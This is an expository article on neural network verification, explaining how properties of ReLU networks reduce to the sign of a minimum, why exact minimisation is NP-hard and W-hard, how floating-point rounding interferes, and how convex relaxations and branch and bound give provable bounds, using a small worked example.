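# Exact minima in piecewise-linear neural network verification: why they are hard to compute, and what an approximate answer can prove

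## Verification as a question about the sign of a minimum

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set, not just those tested. The requirement might be that no slight change to a photograph alters the label an image classifier gives it, or that a network advising pilots never recommends a turn towards a nearby aircraft. Many such requirements can be checked by arranging the network to have a single output, f, and determining whether f*, the smallest value of f over all permitted inputs, is greater than zero.

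Much of the field uses optimisation software for this problem, but there are two difficulties. The networks in common use make f a nonconvex function with a very large number of pieces, so finding f* exactly can take impractically long. Solvers also round their arithmetic and stop once an answer is close enough, so a reported minimum of 0.000001 does not by itself prove that f* is positive. People still build verifiers despite these difficulties. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen tools that entered that year's contest.

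### Networks, input sets and properties

The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a feed-forward network as a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function. The activation function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It takes the weighted sum plus bias, called the pre-activation z, and returns max(0, z). It therefore passes z on unchanged when z is positive and outputs zero when z is negative.

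If each ReLU is fixed as either on or off, every layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and so does the whole network. The inputs that produce a given on/off pattern form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, as Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) show layer by layer in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is therefore *piecewise linear*, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many polyhedra, the function is linear plus a constant on each, and the pieces join without jumps. Piecewise-linear networks can also include convolutional layers and max-pooling units, which output the largest of several values, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) covers both. Networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid are not piecewise linear.

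A verification problem consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs and a property of the outputs. The input set is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The property is a linear inequality on the outputs, or several such inequalities joined by AND and OR.

### Turning a property into a single output

Take the simplest property first: a·y ≥ b, where y is the vector of network outputs, a is a vector of weights and b is a number. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, append one more layer to the network, with weights a, bias −b and a single output:

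f(x) = a·y(x) − b.

If the minimum f* of this enlarged network is positive, then a·y exceeds b for every permitted input and the property holds. If f* is negative, an input that attains it is a *counterexample*, a permitted input at which the property fails. If f* = 0, the property holds when stated as a·y ≥ b but fails when stated as a·y > b. The 2017 paper states its properties with ≥ but searches for counterexamples with f ≤ 0, so the two tests disagree at exactly zero. The 2020 version removes this inconsistency by using strict inequalities. The difference is small, but rounding errors matter most when values are very close to zero.

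Both papers use as an example a toy network with two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and the output y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), which equals −|x₁ + x₂|. The property to verify is y > −5. The extra layer gives f = y + 5, whose minimum is 1, reached at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2). So the property holds with a margin of 1.

Any AND/OR combination of linear inequalities can be expressed as a few extra layers ending in one scalar output. An OR of inequalities aᵢ·y > bᵢ is true when the largest aᵢ·y − bᵢ is positive, so a max-pooling unit can express it. An AND is true when the smallest is positive, and max-pooling can express this too, because a minimum is the negative of a maximum of negatives. ReLUs can replace the max-pooling unit because max(u, v) = ReLU(u − v) + ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v), a three-unit network that Bollig uses as a first example. This rewriting lets a single procedure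 handle every property of this form, although, as Bunel and colleagues point out, it doesn't make any of them easier to solve.

Classifier robustness is the best-known example. Suppose a network gives the image x₀ the label k, meaning that output k is the largest. The input set is every image in which each pixel differs from x₀ by at most ε. The property is an AND because output k must beat every other output, so the scalar to minimise is the smallest of the differences yₖ − yⱼ over all rival labels j. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, keep the differences as a vector and require every entry to be at least zero, which is equivalent except that a tie counts as a success.

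The same form appears in other fields, such as control theory. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that stays positive away from a system's resting point and shrinks over time, which implies that the system settles. *Hyperlyve* (2026) studies Lyapunov functions that are themselves neural networks, and part of the task is to prove that such a network is positive throughout a region. The competition files describe the counterexample rather than the property, so a tool proves the property by showing that no counterexample exists.

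### Upper and lower bounds, and a running example

A *lower bound* is a number proved to lie at or below f*, and an *upper bound* is a number proved to lie at or above it. Upper bounds are easy to compute, because the value of f at any permitted x is at least the minimum. A lower bound must hold for all permitted inputs, so evaluating f at individual points cannot establish one without some further argument.

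A network with one input and three ReLUs is enough to see the difference:

f(x) = c − ReLU(x) − 0.8·ReLU(−x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The constant c moves the whole graph up or down. The switches flip at x = 0 and x = 0.5, so the graph has three pieces.

| Piece | f(x) on it | Value at left end | Value at right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | c + 0.8x | c − 0.8 | c |
| 0 to 0.5 | c − x | c | c − 0.5 |
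| 0.5 to 1 | c + x − 1 | c − 0.5 | c |

The graph rises from x = −1 to a peak at 0, falls to a valley at 0.5 and rises again. It has two local minima, c − 0.8 at x = −1 and c − 0.5 at x = 0.5, so f* = c − 0.8.

The function f is *nonlinear*, since a straight line through its two endpoints would pass through c − 0.4 at x = 0, where f equals c. It is also *nonconvex*. A convex function never rises above the line segment joining two points of its graph, but halfway between the two valleys, at x = −0.25, f is at c − 0.2 while the segment joining them is at c − 0.65. Nonconvexity makes the minimum hard to find, because every local minimum of a convex function is also global, and f has a local minimum that is not.

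Now set c = 0.7, so that f* = −0.1 and the property is false. Gradient descent, the standard method for training networks and for searching their inputs, repeatedly computes the slope at the current point and steps downhill. Started at x = 0.2, where the slope is −1, it moves right and stops at x = 0.5, where the value is 0.2 and every nearby point is higher. To reach the deeper valley, it would first have to climb to 0.7 at x = 0, and the slope near x = 0.5 does not indicate that a lower value lies beyond that peak. This run shows that f* ≤ 0.2, which does not determine the sign of f*. Started at x = −0.2, gradient descent moves left to x = −1, where the value of −0.1 refutes the property.

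Random testing is no better at proving a property. The counterexamples fill the range from −1 to −0.875, a sixteenth of the interval, so ten uniformly random test points miss all of them slightly more than half the time. A failed search of either kind is not a proof because, as Bunel and colleagues write, one must show that no counterexamples can exist, "and not simply that none could be found".

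The minimum of this small network is easy to compute. A linear function on a bounded piece takes its minimum at a corner, so we can evaluate f at −1, 0, 0.5 and 1 and keep the smallest value. *Hyperlyve* uses the same fact to check positivity at the corners of every region. Larger networks can have too many regions for this. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks commonly used as a benchmark have 300 ReLUs each, which allows 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns. Many of those patterns match no input, but the general problem is NP-hard, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

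### Computing f*, approximating it and deciding its sign

"Solving" a verification problem can mean computing f* exactly, finding a number close to f*, or deciding whether f* is positive. An exact value would accomplish all three and also give the margin. But verification doesn't require it, as Bunel and colleagues note, because either of two results that are easier to obtain is enough to determine the sign.

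A positive lower bound L on the minimum f* is enough to prove the property, even if L is far below f*, because f* ≥ L > 0. In the running example with c = 2, the first two ReLUs each output at most 1 and the third outputs at least 0, so f is at least 2 − 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. This bound proves the property, although the true minimum is 1.2. Such layer-by-layer reasoning is called interval bound propagation. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) applies it to electricity grids, replacing an exact worst case with bounds that a computer can calculate quickly.

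The other is a single genuine counterexample, which need not be the worst one. With c = 0.7, the point x = −0.9 gives f = −0.02, so the property is false whatever the value of f at x = −1. In their 2017 experiments, Bunel and colleagues had their solver minimise the output but stopped it at the first negative value. Branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and discards those that cannot affect the answer, can save work in the same way. It can discard a case as soon as that case's lower bound is above zero, even if the case might contain the minimum.

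A genuine counterexample must lie inside the permitted input set, and even a small violation disqualifies it. Let c = 0.80004, so that f* = 0.00004 and the property holds. A tool that accepts x = −1.0001 as close enough to −1 will compute f = −0.00004 there and wrongly report a violation. Earlier editions of the competition allowed such a tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the original property while another refuted the same property on a slightly larger input set. Since 2026 the organisers have checked submitted inputs against the original input set with no tolerance.

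Approximating the minimum is a different task from deciding its sign. Dutta and colleagues alternate local descent with a global search to get a guaranteed bound within a chosen distance δ of the true optimum. In the running example with c = 0.7 and δ = 0.05, descent from x = 0.2 stops at f = 0.2. A global solver then looks for any permitted point with f ≤ 0.15 and may return x = −0.8. Descent from there reaches f = −0.1, the solver finds no point with f ≤ −0.15, and the procedure ends with the lower bound −0.15. The true minimum must lie between −0.15 and −0.1, which also settles the sign. With c = 0.82, the best point found would have the value 0.02 and the guaranteed lower bound would be −0.03, which is accurate to within δ but leaves the sign open. When |f*| is smaller than δ, accuracy to within δ may not be enough to determine the sign.

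Repeated sign decisions can also approximate the minimum f*. Subtracting a number d from the output and deciding the sign of the new minimum shows whether f* exceeds d. Repeating this with d at the middle of the remaining range halves the range each time, so fifteen decisions narrow a range of width 2 to less than 0.0001. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, compared this bisection, using the verifier Marabou, with a version of Marabou that optimises directly. On 180 problems of optimising an output of the collision-avoidance networks, direct optimisation finished 97 within two hours each and bisection finished 82. On 200 problems of finding the smallest change to an image of a handwritten digit that causes an error, bisection finished 29 and direct optimisation 14.

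The same paper measures how far gradient-based searches fall short of true optima. The three methods tested had median running times under half a second, and the best of them often came close to the exact value, but on some problems the gap was substantial. Such searches are well suited to finding counterexamples, but they cannot prove that none exist, because the result doesn't show how close it is to the true minimum.

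### Sound and complete verifiers

Szász and colleagues call a verifier *sound* if it never declares a false property true, and *complete* if it declares every true property true, given enough time. Either quality is of little use alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. They also mention a less trivial case, a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none. This program is complete, but it wrongly answers "true" on the running example with c = 0.7 when the search starts at 0.2. The interval argument is sound but not complete, because for c = 1 it yields only f ≥ −0.8 and so reaches no verdict on a property that holds with a margin of 0.2.

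Papers use "sound" and "complete" in different ways. Strong and colleagues call an algorithm complete if every violation it reports is real. Bunel and colleagues reserve "unsound" for methods that can only disprove some false properties, a description that fits gradient search. The same tool can therefore be labelled differently in different papers.

### Floating-point numbers

So far we have treated f as a function on the real numbers, but computers mostly calculate with floating-point numbers. These have the form s × 2ᵉ, where e is an integer and s, the significand, has 24 binary digits in single precision and 53 in double precision, or roughly 7 and 16 decimal digits. Most decimal fractions have no exact representation in this form. *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* gives 0.1 as an example. The IEEE 754 standard, which virtually all modern processors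 follow according to IEEE's *Floating-point arithmetic*, requires each basic operation to return the exact result if it fits the format and a rounded one if it does not. With rounding to the nearest number, a single operation normally has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. Because rounding happens after every operation, the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 binary digits and is rounded to 2²⁴. Doing the subtraction first and then adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

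Errors of this size rarely matter when f* is far from zero, but they can change the result when it is close. If c = 0.80000001 in the running example, then f* is 10⁻⁸ and the property f > 0 holds. But single precision stores 0.8 and 0.80000001 as the same number, so a program evaluating f at x = −1 gets exactly 0 and would report a counterexample. A trained network's weights are usually floating-point numbers already, and most verifiers treat the stored values as exact and analyse the real-number function they define, which avoids errors from rounding the weights. Rounding errors can still arise in the arithmetic, both when the network runs and when the solver analyses it.

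## What complexity theorems prove about exact minimisation

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In verification, the size N is the number of bits needed to write down the network, the input set and the property. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of N. The theorems below assume exact arithmetic on fractions, so the difficulty they describe is not caused by rounding.

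### Linear programs and on/off patterns

A network without ReLUs computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Minimising such a function subject to linear inequalities is a *linear program*, and algorithms exist that solve every linear program in polynomial time. Networks whose only activation function is the identity are therefore easy to verify, as Bollig points out.

Fixing every ReLU as on or off also produces a linear program, because f is then linear. Each unit that is on adds the constraint z ≥ 0 on its pre-activation z, and each unit that is off adds z ≤ 0. The one-input network from before, f(x) = c − ReLU(x) − 0.8·ReLU(−x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) on the interval from −1 to 1, has three ReLUs and therefore eight on/off patterns. For the pattern off, on, off, the linear program is to minimise c + 0.8x for x between −1 and 0, and its minimum is c − 0.8. Three of the eight patterns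 match an interval of inputs, two match only the point x = 0, and three match no input, so their linear programs have no solution. The other five linear programs each have a minimum, and the smallest of these is f*.

This is already an exact algorithm. It solves 2ᵏ linear programs, where k is the number of *undecided* ReLUs, those whose pre-activation can be positive or negative on the permitted inputs. Twenty undecided units mean about a million linear programs, which a computer can manage, but 300 mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Units known to stay on or to stay off don't add to k, since each of them is linear on the permitted inputs. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, conclude that verification takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because 2ᵏ is then bounded by a constant. The running time is exponential only because the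 algorithm tries every pattern, and a cleverer algorithm might conceivably find the right one without trying so many.

### Turning a logic formula into a network

The standard evidence against such an algorithm is NP-hardness. A yes/no problem belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

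To prove a new problem NP-hard, one translates a known NP-hard problem into it. The usual choice for neural networks is 3SAT. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses, each an OR of three literals, where a literal is a true/false variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. For example:

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or not X₂ or X₃).

The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and builds the formula from small components called gadgets.

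| Gadget | What it computes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Not | 1 − x | Swaps 0 and 1 |
| Or | 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v − w) | Gives 0 if u, v and w are all 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1 |
| And | The sum of the clause values | Equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true |
| Boolean test | ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ | Gives 0 if x is 0 or 1, and some other value otherwise |

The first clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃). In the second, 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂ replace the negated variables, and the clause simplifies to 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1). Their sum is

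y = 2 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1).

The assignment (1, 0, 0) gives y = 2, so it satisfies both clauses. The first clause fails at (0, 0, 0) and the second fails at (1, 1, 0), so y = 1 in both cases.

So far the construction works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but a network also accepts every real number in between. Setting all the inputs to ½ makes every literal ½, so the three literals in a clause add up to 1.5 and the or gadget outputs 1. Without a further check, every formula would appear satisfiable, including contradictory ones. Linear inequalities on the inputs cannot exclude ½, because any set of them that allows both 0 and 1 also allows ½. The Boolean test therefore adds one output per variable, and the property requires each of these outputs to be 0 and y to equal the number of clauses. Some input then meets all the requirements exactly when the formula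 is satisfiable. The network is only slightly larger than the formula, so a fast algorithm for finding such inputs would also solve 3SAT quickly.

### The first proof and its repair

In *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced the verifier of the same name, Guy Katz and colleagues first claimed that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange see no reason to doubt the claim, but they found a gap in each half of the proof.

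One gap was in the Boolean test, which originally used a small tolerance ε and computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1). Katz and colleagues asserted that, for x between 0 and 1, the result lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. But every x between 0 and 1 passes this test for any ε up to ½. For example, with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both ReLUs output 0. The all-½ input therefore passes, so every formula would count as satisfiable under the original construction. The table above gives Sälzer and Lange's repaired test, which amounts to setting ε = ½ in the old formula and requiring the result to be exactly ½. This happens only when x is 0 or 1.

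The other gap was in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues proposed the input as the short proof, since anyone can run the network on it and check the output. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they did not show that a suitable input with a manageable number of digits always exists. If every counterexample to some property needed exponentially many digits, writing one down would take exponential time. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern as the proof. It takes one bit per ReLU, and the checker solves the corresponding linear program. By a standard theorem, a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one with polynomially many bits, so a false property always has a counterexample short enough to write down.

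The paper's earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), reports that Katz and colleagues fixed the Boolean test differently in an extended version of their own article, but that the bound on the input was still missing.

Bollig shows that proving a property for all inputs is *coNP-complete*. coNP is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short, checkable proof, which here is a single counterexample. If every true property also had a short, checkable proof, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt. Any general scheme for certifying true properties will therefore probably need certificates that, for some networks, grow faster than any power of N.

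### One hidden layer is enough

A natural hope is that simple networks escape. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They merge the gadgets and drop the separate test outputs. Their construction asks whether the output can reach a particular value, and it becomes a minimisation problem when one subtracts the output from that value:

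f(x) = Σ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) + Σ ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's three literals),

with every input between 0 and 1. The first sum runs over the variables and penalises inputs that are not 0 or 1. On this range min(x, 1 − x) is just the Boolean test with its sign reversed, so it takes two ReLUs. The second sum runs over the clauses and adds 1 for each clause that a true/false assignment leaves unsatisfied. Neither sum can be negative, so f* = 0 if the formula is satisfiable and f* > 0 if it is not. For the two-clause formula above, f has eight ReLUs and reaches 0 at (1, 0, 0).

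If each clause contains three different variables, a restriction under which 3SAT is still NP-hard, then f* is either 0 or at least 1. Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable. Take any permitted x, let s be the value of the first sum, and round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded point violates some clause, so all three of that clause's literals are 0 there. At x, these literals add up to at most s, so the clause contributes at least 1 − s to the second sum. Hence f(x) is at least s + (1 − s) = 1.

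So f* is either 0 or at least 1. Subtracting ½ from the output gives a network whose minimum is either −½ or at least ½. Telling these cases apart is NP-hard, so the problem is NP-hard even without near-ties. However, the range of f grows with the number of variables and clauses, so the margin shrinks relative to that range.

The problem also stays NP-hard when every weight and bias must be zero, a fixed negative number or a fixed positive number. Sälzer and Lange prove this for any choice of the two nonzero numbers, using networks with several layers and several outputs.

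### Networks with few inputs

In the 3SAT construction the number of inputs grows with the formula, but many control networks have only a handful of inputs. For these networks there is a better method than trying all 2ᵏ on/off patterns. The pre-activation of a ReLU in the first hidden layer is zero along a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs. Ten lines divide the plane into at most 56 regions, far fewer than the 1,024 on/off patterns of ten ReLUs. n hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most about nᵈ regions.

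*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into an algorithm. The algorithm lists the regions of the first hidden layer and records the linear formula that the network computes on each. Within each region, the pre-activations of the next layer are also linear, so their zero surfaces cut the region into smaller pieces. The algorithm keeps the pieces with nonzero volume, repeats this for every layer, and then solves one linear program per final region. For a network with ℓ layers (counting the output layer but not the inputs) and at most n ReLUs in each hidden layer, the running time is about n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in N.

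The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. Fifty hyperplanes divide five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, so six layers produce at most that number to the sixth power, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸ regions. This is far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns of 300 ReLUs, but still too many to enumerate.

When d is small, an algorithm with a running time such as 2ᵈ × N² could be much faster than one that takes Nᵈ, because the power of N would not depend on d. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, 2ᵈ × N² is about a billion, while Nᵈ is 10³⁰. Problems that have an algorithm of this kind are called *fixed-parameter tractable*.

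The evidence against this ideal is *W-hardness*, which plays the role for fixed-parameter algorithms that NP-hardness plays for polynomial-time ones. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain successively more problems, and the higher classes correspond to logic circuits with more levels of gates that combine many inputs. A problem is W[1]-hard with respect to d if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in W[1]. One problem in W[1] is *clique*, the problem of deciding whether a set of points, some pairs of which are linked, contains k points that are all linked to one another. Most researchers believe that clique has no fixed-parameter algorithm in k.

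Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ℓ-layer network f has a positive output for some input is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to the input dimension d. The result also applies to minimisation, because reversing the sign of the last layer's weights and bias turns f into −f, and f has a positive output exactly when the minimum of −f is negative.

For one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues start from a version of the clique problem in which every point has one of k colours and the clique must contain one point of each colour. They give every point a whole-number label. The network has one input per colour, and setting that input to a point's label chooses that point. The network adds a narrow triangular spike of height 1 wherever an input equals the label of a point of its colour. For every link, it adds another spike, which peaks where the inputs for the two linked points' colours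 add up to the sum of the points' labels. Three ReLUs are enough for each spike.

No two pairs of labels can have the same sum. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, a link between points 1 and 4 would also count as a link between 2 and 3, since both pairs add up to 5. The labels 1, 2, 4 and 8 avoid this. If there is a clique with one point of every colour, all the spikes can be at full height together, and the maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2. Otherwise, at least one colour or pair of colours contributes nothing, and the maximum is at least 1 lower. For three colours, the maximum is 6 with a clique and at most 5 without one.

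The same construction also bounds the running time if the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is true. This unproven but widely used conjecture states that the worst-case time for solving 3SAT with n variables grows exponentially in n, which rules out a running time such as 2^√n. It is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and it implies that the exponent in the running time for clique must grow in proportion to k. Because the constructed network has exactly k inputs, the exponent for verification must grow in proportion to the input dimension d.

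Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input (d = 1) if the number of layers is unlimited. One number can encode a list in its digits, as 407 encodes 4, 0 and 7, and each hidden layer can extract one digit and pass it on. The running example had one input and was trivial to minimise, but its three ReLUs were all in one layer.

Froese and colleagues call the enumeration method "essentially optimal", referring to the growth of the exponent, not its constant factor. They rule out, for example, a running time of N^(ℓ + d). They leave open whether, for a fixed number of layers, an algorithm could run in time n^(cd) with c below 1. Such an improvement could matter in practice, since halving the exponent would reduce 1.8 × 10³⁸ to about 1.3 × 10¹⁹.

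### Approximate minima are hard too

Froese and colleagues credit *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) with the proof that even approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, and they add that it is W-hard with respect to d. An algorithm with a multiplicative guarantee returns a number that is at most the true maximum and at least a fixed fraction of it, such as a thousandth. It must return 0 when the maximum is 0 and a positive number when the maximum is positive, so its answer reveals whether the maximum is positive, however small the fraction.

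How much a multiplicative approximation reveals depends on where zero lies. With 100 colours, the clique network has a maximum of 5,050 if there is a clique and at most 5,049 if there isn't. It is easy to give a single value within one per cent of both, but that value doesn't show whether there is a clique. Subtracting 5,049 from the output changes the possible maxima to 1 and at most 0, and any multiplicative approximation would then distinguish the two cases. Verification always has this second form, because it compares the output with zero.

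The other kind of guarantee is additive, meaning that the algorithm returns a number within δ of f*. Achieving this is also NP-hard for every fixed δ. Multiplying the weights and bias of the last layer by a positive number λ multiplies every output, and therefore f*, by λ without changing any signs. The one-hidden-layer network for 3SAT has a minimum of either 0 or at least 1. Multiplying its last layer by 2,001 makes the minimum either 0 or at least 2,001, so an answer within 1,000 of the minimum still distinguishes the two cases.

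Rescaling also shows that an absolute error has no fixed meaning. Scaling down a classifier's last layer can shrink its margin from 0.2 to 0.0000002 without changing the labels it assigns. An error guarantee is informative only relative to something else, such as the range of f over the permitted inputs.

### How small a nonzero minimum can be

An algorithm that can compute f* to any requested accuracy can determine the sign of f* whenever f* is nonzero. The accuracy needed depends on how close to zero a nonzero minimum can be.

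When the input set is bounded, f attains its minimum at a corner of one of its regions. The corner solves d linear equations in d unknowns, so by Cramer's rule each coordinate is a ratio of two determinants. With rational weights, the determinants are sums of products of the given numbers, and their length in bits is polynomial in N. Sälzer and Lange use this fact to show that short counterexamples exist. The minimum f* is therefore a fraction p/q, where p and q have at most B bits each and B is a polynomial in N. If f* is not zero, then |f*| is at least 1/q, which is more than 2^(−B).

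For one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues use a bound of 4d²(d + 1)(N + 1) bits when they locate a point inside each region. With d = 5 inputs and a description of N = 10,000 bits, this is about six million bits. Such general bounds are usually far too pessimistic, but minima that are exponentially small in the size of the network do occur. If c = 4/5 + 2⁻²⁰⁰ in the running example, then f* = 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and writing down c takes only a few hundred bits. Small minima can also occur when each weight takes only a few bits to write down. For example, a chain of 60 ReLUs that each halve their input turns the interval from 1 to 2 into outputs whose minimum is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹.

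No fixed number of digits, including double precision, is therefore enough for all networks. But B is only polynomial in N, so exact arithmetic slows each linear program by a polynomial factor, whereas the number of patterns can be exponential.

The bound on the denominator also means that a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding signs would give a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the exact minimum f*. Two different fractions whose denominators are at most Q differ by at least 1/Q². Bisection can narrow the range containing f* until it is shorter than this. Only one candidate fraction then remains, and a standard calculation finds it. Bisection needs roughly two sign decisions for each bit in Q, plus a few more for the width of the starting range.

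### What the theorems leave open about trained networks

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails to find the exact minimum for some networks. The theorems identify only the hard networks built in their proofs, which encode formulas and graphs and do not come from training. The theorems also describe how running time grows with N, so they do not give a running time for any particular network.

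A guarantee that a network has few regions, and that they are easy to list, would make exact minimisation easier. Froese and colleagues note that small, sparse weights are not enough, because each ReLU in their one-hidden-layer constructions has only a constant number of nonzero weights, all of moderate size. They do not know which natural assumptions would ensure few, easily listed regions, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy those assumptions. How long verifiers take on trained networks therefore has to be measured.

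The difficulty also depends on the input set. If x in the running example is restricted to values between −1 and −0.5, the first and third ReLUs are always off and the second is always on, so a single linear program gives the exact minimum. An image network may have very few undecided ReLUs when each pixel can change only slightly, and many more when pixels can change further.

Another option is to choose an architecture that makes exact minimisation easy. In an *input-convex* ReLU network, all weights after the first layer are zero or positive. The output is then a convex function of the input, and a linear program can find its minimum over a box exactly. This is enough to check whether the output stays positive. However, a classifier's margin yₖ − yⱼ is the difference of two convex outputs, which is generally not convex.

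## Convex lower bounds and case splitting in theory

Solving a linear program for every on/off pattern takes too long when hundreds of ReLUs are undecided. Most verifiers instead start with a *relaxation*, an easier problem that allows every solution of the original and some extra ones. Its minimum is therefore a lower bound on f*. If this bound is not positive, the verifier splits the problem into cases and computes a bound for each. The bounds below assume exact arithmetic.

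### The triangle relaxation

Take an undecided ReLU with output y, whose pre-activation z is known to lie between l and u, where l < 0 < u. Its graph consists of two line segments that meet at the origin. The smallest convex set containing this graph, called its *convex hull*, is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

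*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) uses these inequalities to build a linear approximation of a whole network. Replacing every undecided ReLU with a triangle makes all the constraints linear, so a single linear program gives a lower bound on f*.

In the running example with c = 0.9, the true minimum is 0.1, at x = −1. Write p, q and r for the outputs of the three ReLUs, so that f = 0.9 − p − 0.8q + 2r. In the relaxation, f is smallest when p and q lie on the top sides of their triangles, where p = (1 + x)/2 and q = (1 − x)/2. Substituting these gives f = −0.1x + 2r, where r must be at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. The relaxed minimum is therefore −0.05, at x = 0.5. At that point the triangles allow p = 0.75 and q = 0.25, although the real outputs are 0.5 and 0. The bound is much better than the −0.9 from interval propagation, but it is still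 negative, so it does not determine the sign of the true minimum.

Faster methods avoid the linear program by keeping only one upper and one lower line for each ReLU. The verifiers CROWN and DeepPoly do this, substituting the lines backwards through the network until only the inputs remain. The lower line can be y ≥ λz for any slope λ between 0 and 1. In the example, λ = 0 for the third ReLU gives the bound −0.1, λ = 1 gives −2.9, and λ = 0.05 gives −0.1x + 0.1(x − 0.5) = −0.05, which equals the linear program's bound.

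### Splitting the example

We now split the interval at x = 0. On the left half, the first and third ReLUs are off and the second is on, so f = 0.9 + 0.8x and the bound is exactly 0.1. On the right half, p = x and q = 0, but the third ReLU is still undecided. The relaxation still gives the exact minimum of 0.4 because r has a positive weight in f, so only the lower sides of its triangle matter, and these coincide with the ReLU. Both bounds are positive, so two linear programs prove the property.

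After a split, the verifier should also recompute the ranges of the other ReLUs. Suppose it splits at x = 0.5 instead. On the left part, the third ReLU is off, the first has pre-activations between −1 and 0.5, and the second has pre-activations between −0.5 and 1. The bound is 0.1 with these new ranges, but with the old ones it stays at −0.05, the same as before the split. Bunel and colleagues point out that recomputing every range is slow, and that updating only some layers can be enough.

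### The branch-and-bound algorithm

Branch and bound repeats this splitting systematically. Bunel and colleagues' version keeps a list of open cases, along with an upper bound B and a lower bound L on f*. B is the best value found so far.

| Step | What the algorithm does | Running example, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set B to infinity and L to minus infinity, and put the whole problem on the list | One open case, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
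| 2 | While B − L is greater than a chosen ε, take a case off the list | Take the only case |
| 3 | Split it into smaller cases | x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 |
| 4 | For each new case, compute an upper bound from a permitted input and a lower bound from a relaxation | Left: 0.1 and 0.1. Right: 0.4 and 0.4 |
| 5 | If the upper bound is below B, lower B to it and remove listed cases whose lower bounds exceed B | B becomes 0.1 |
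| 6 | If the case's lower bound is below B, add the case to the list; otherwise discard it | Discard both cases |
| 7 | Set L to the smallest lower bound on the list, and return to step 2 | The list is empty, so B is exact |
| 8 | Return B | 0.1 |

The outline doesn't specify which case to take next, how to split it or how to compute the bounds. One way to split a case is to halve the range of an input, such as the one with the widest range. This tightens the ranges in every layer, but a large image network has far more undecided ReLUs than inputs, so splitting only inputs ignores most of the possible splits. The other way is to split a ReLU into its off case (z ≤ 0, y = 0) and its on case (z ≥ 0, y = z). Bunel and colleagues choose which input or ReLU to split using a quick estimate of how much each split would raise the lower bound.

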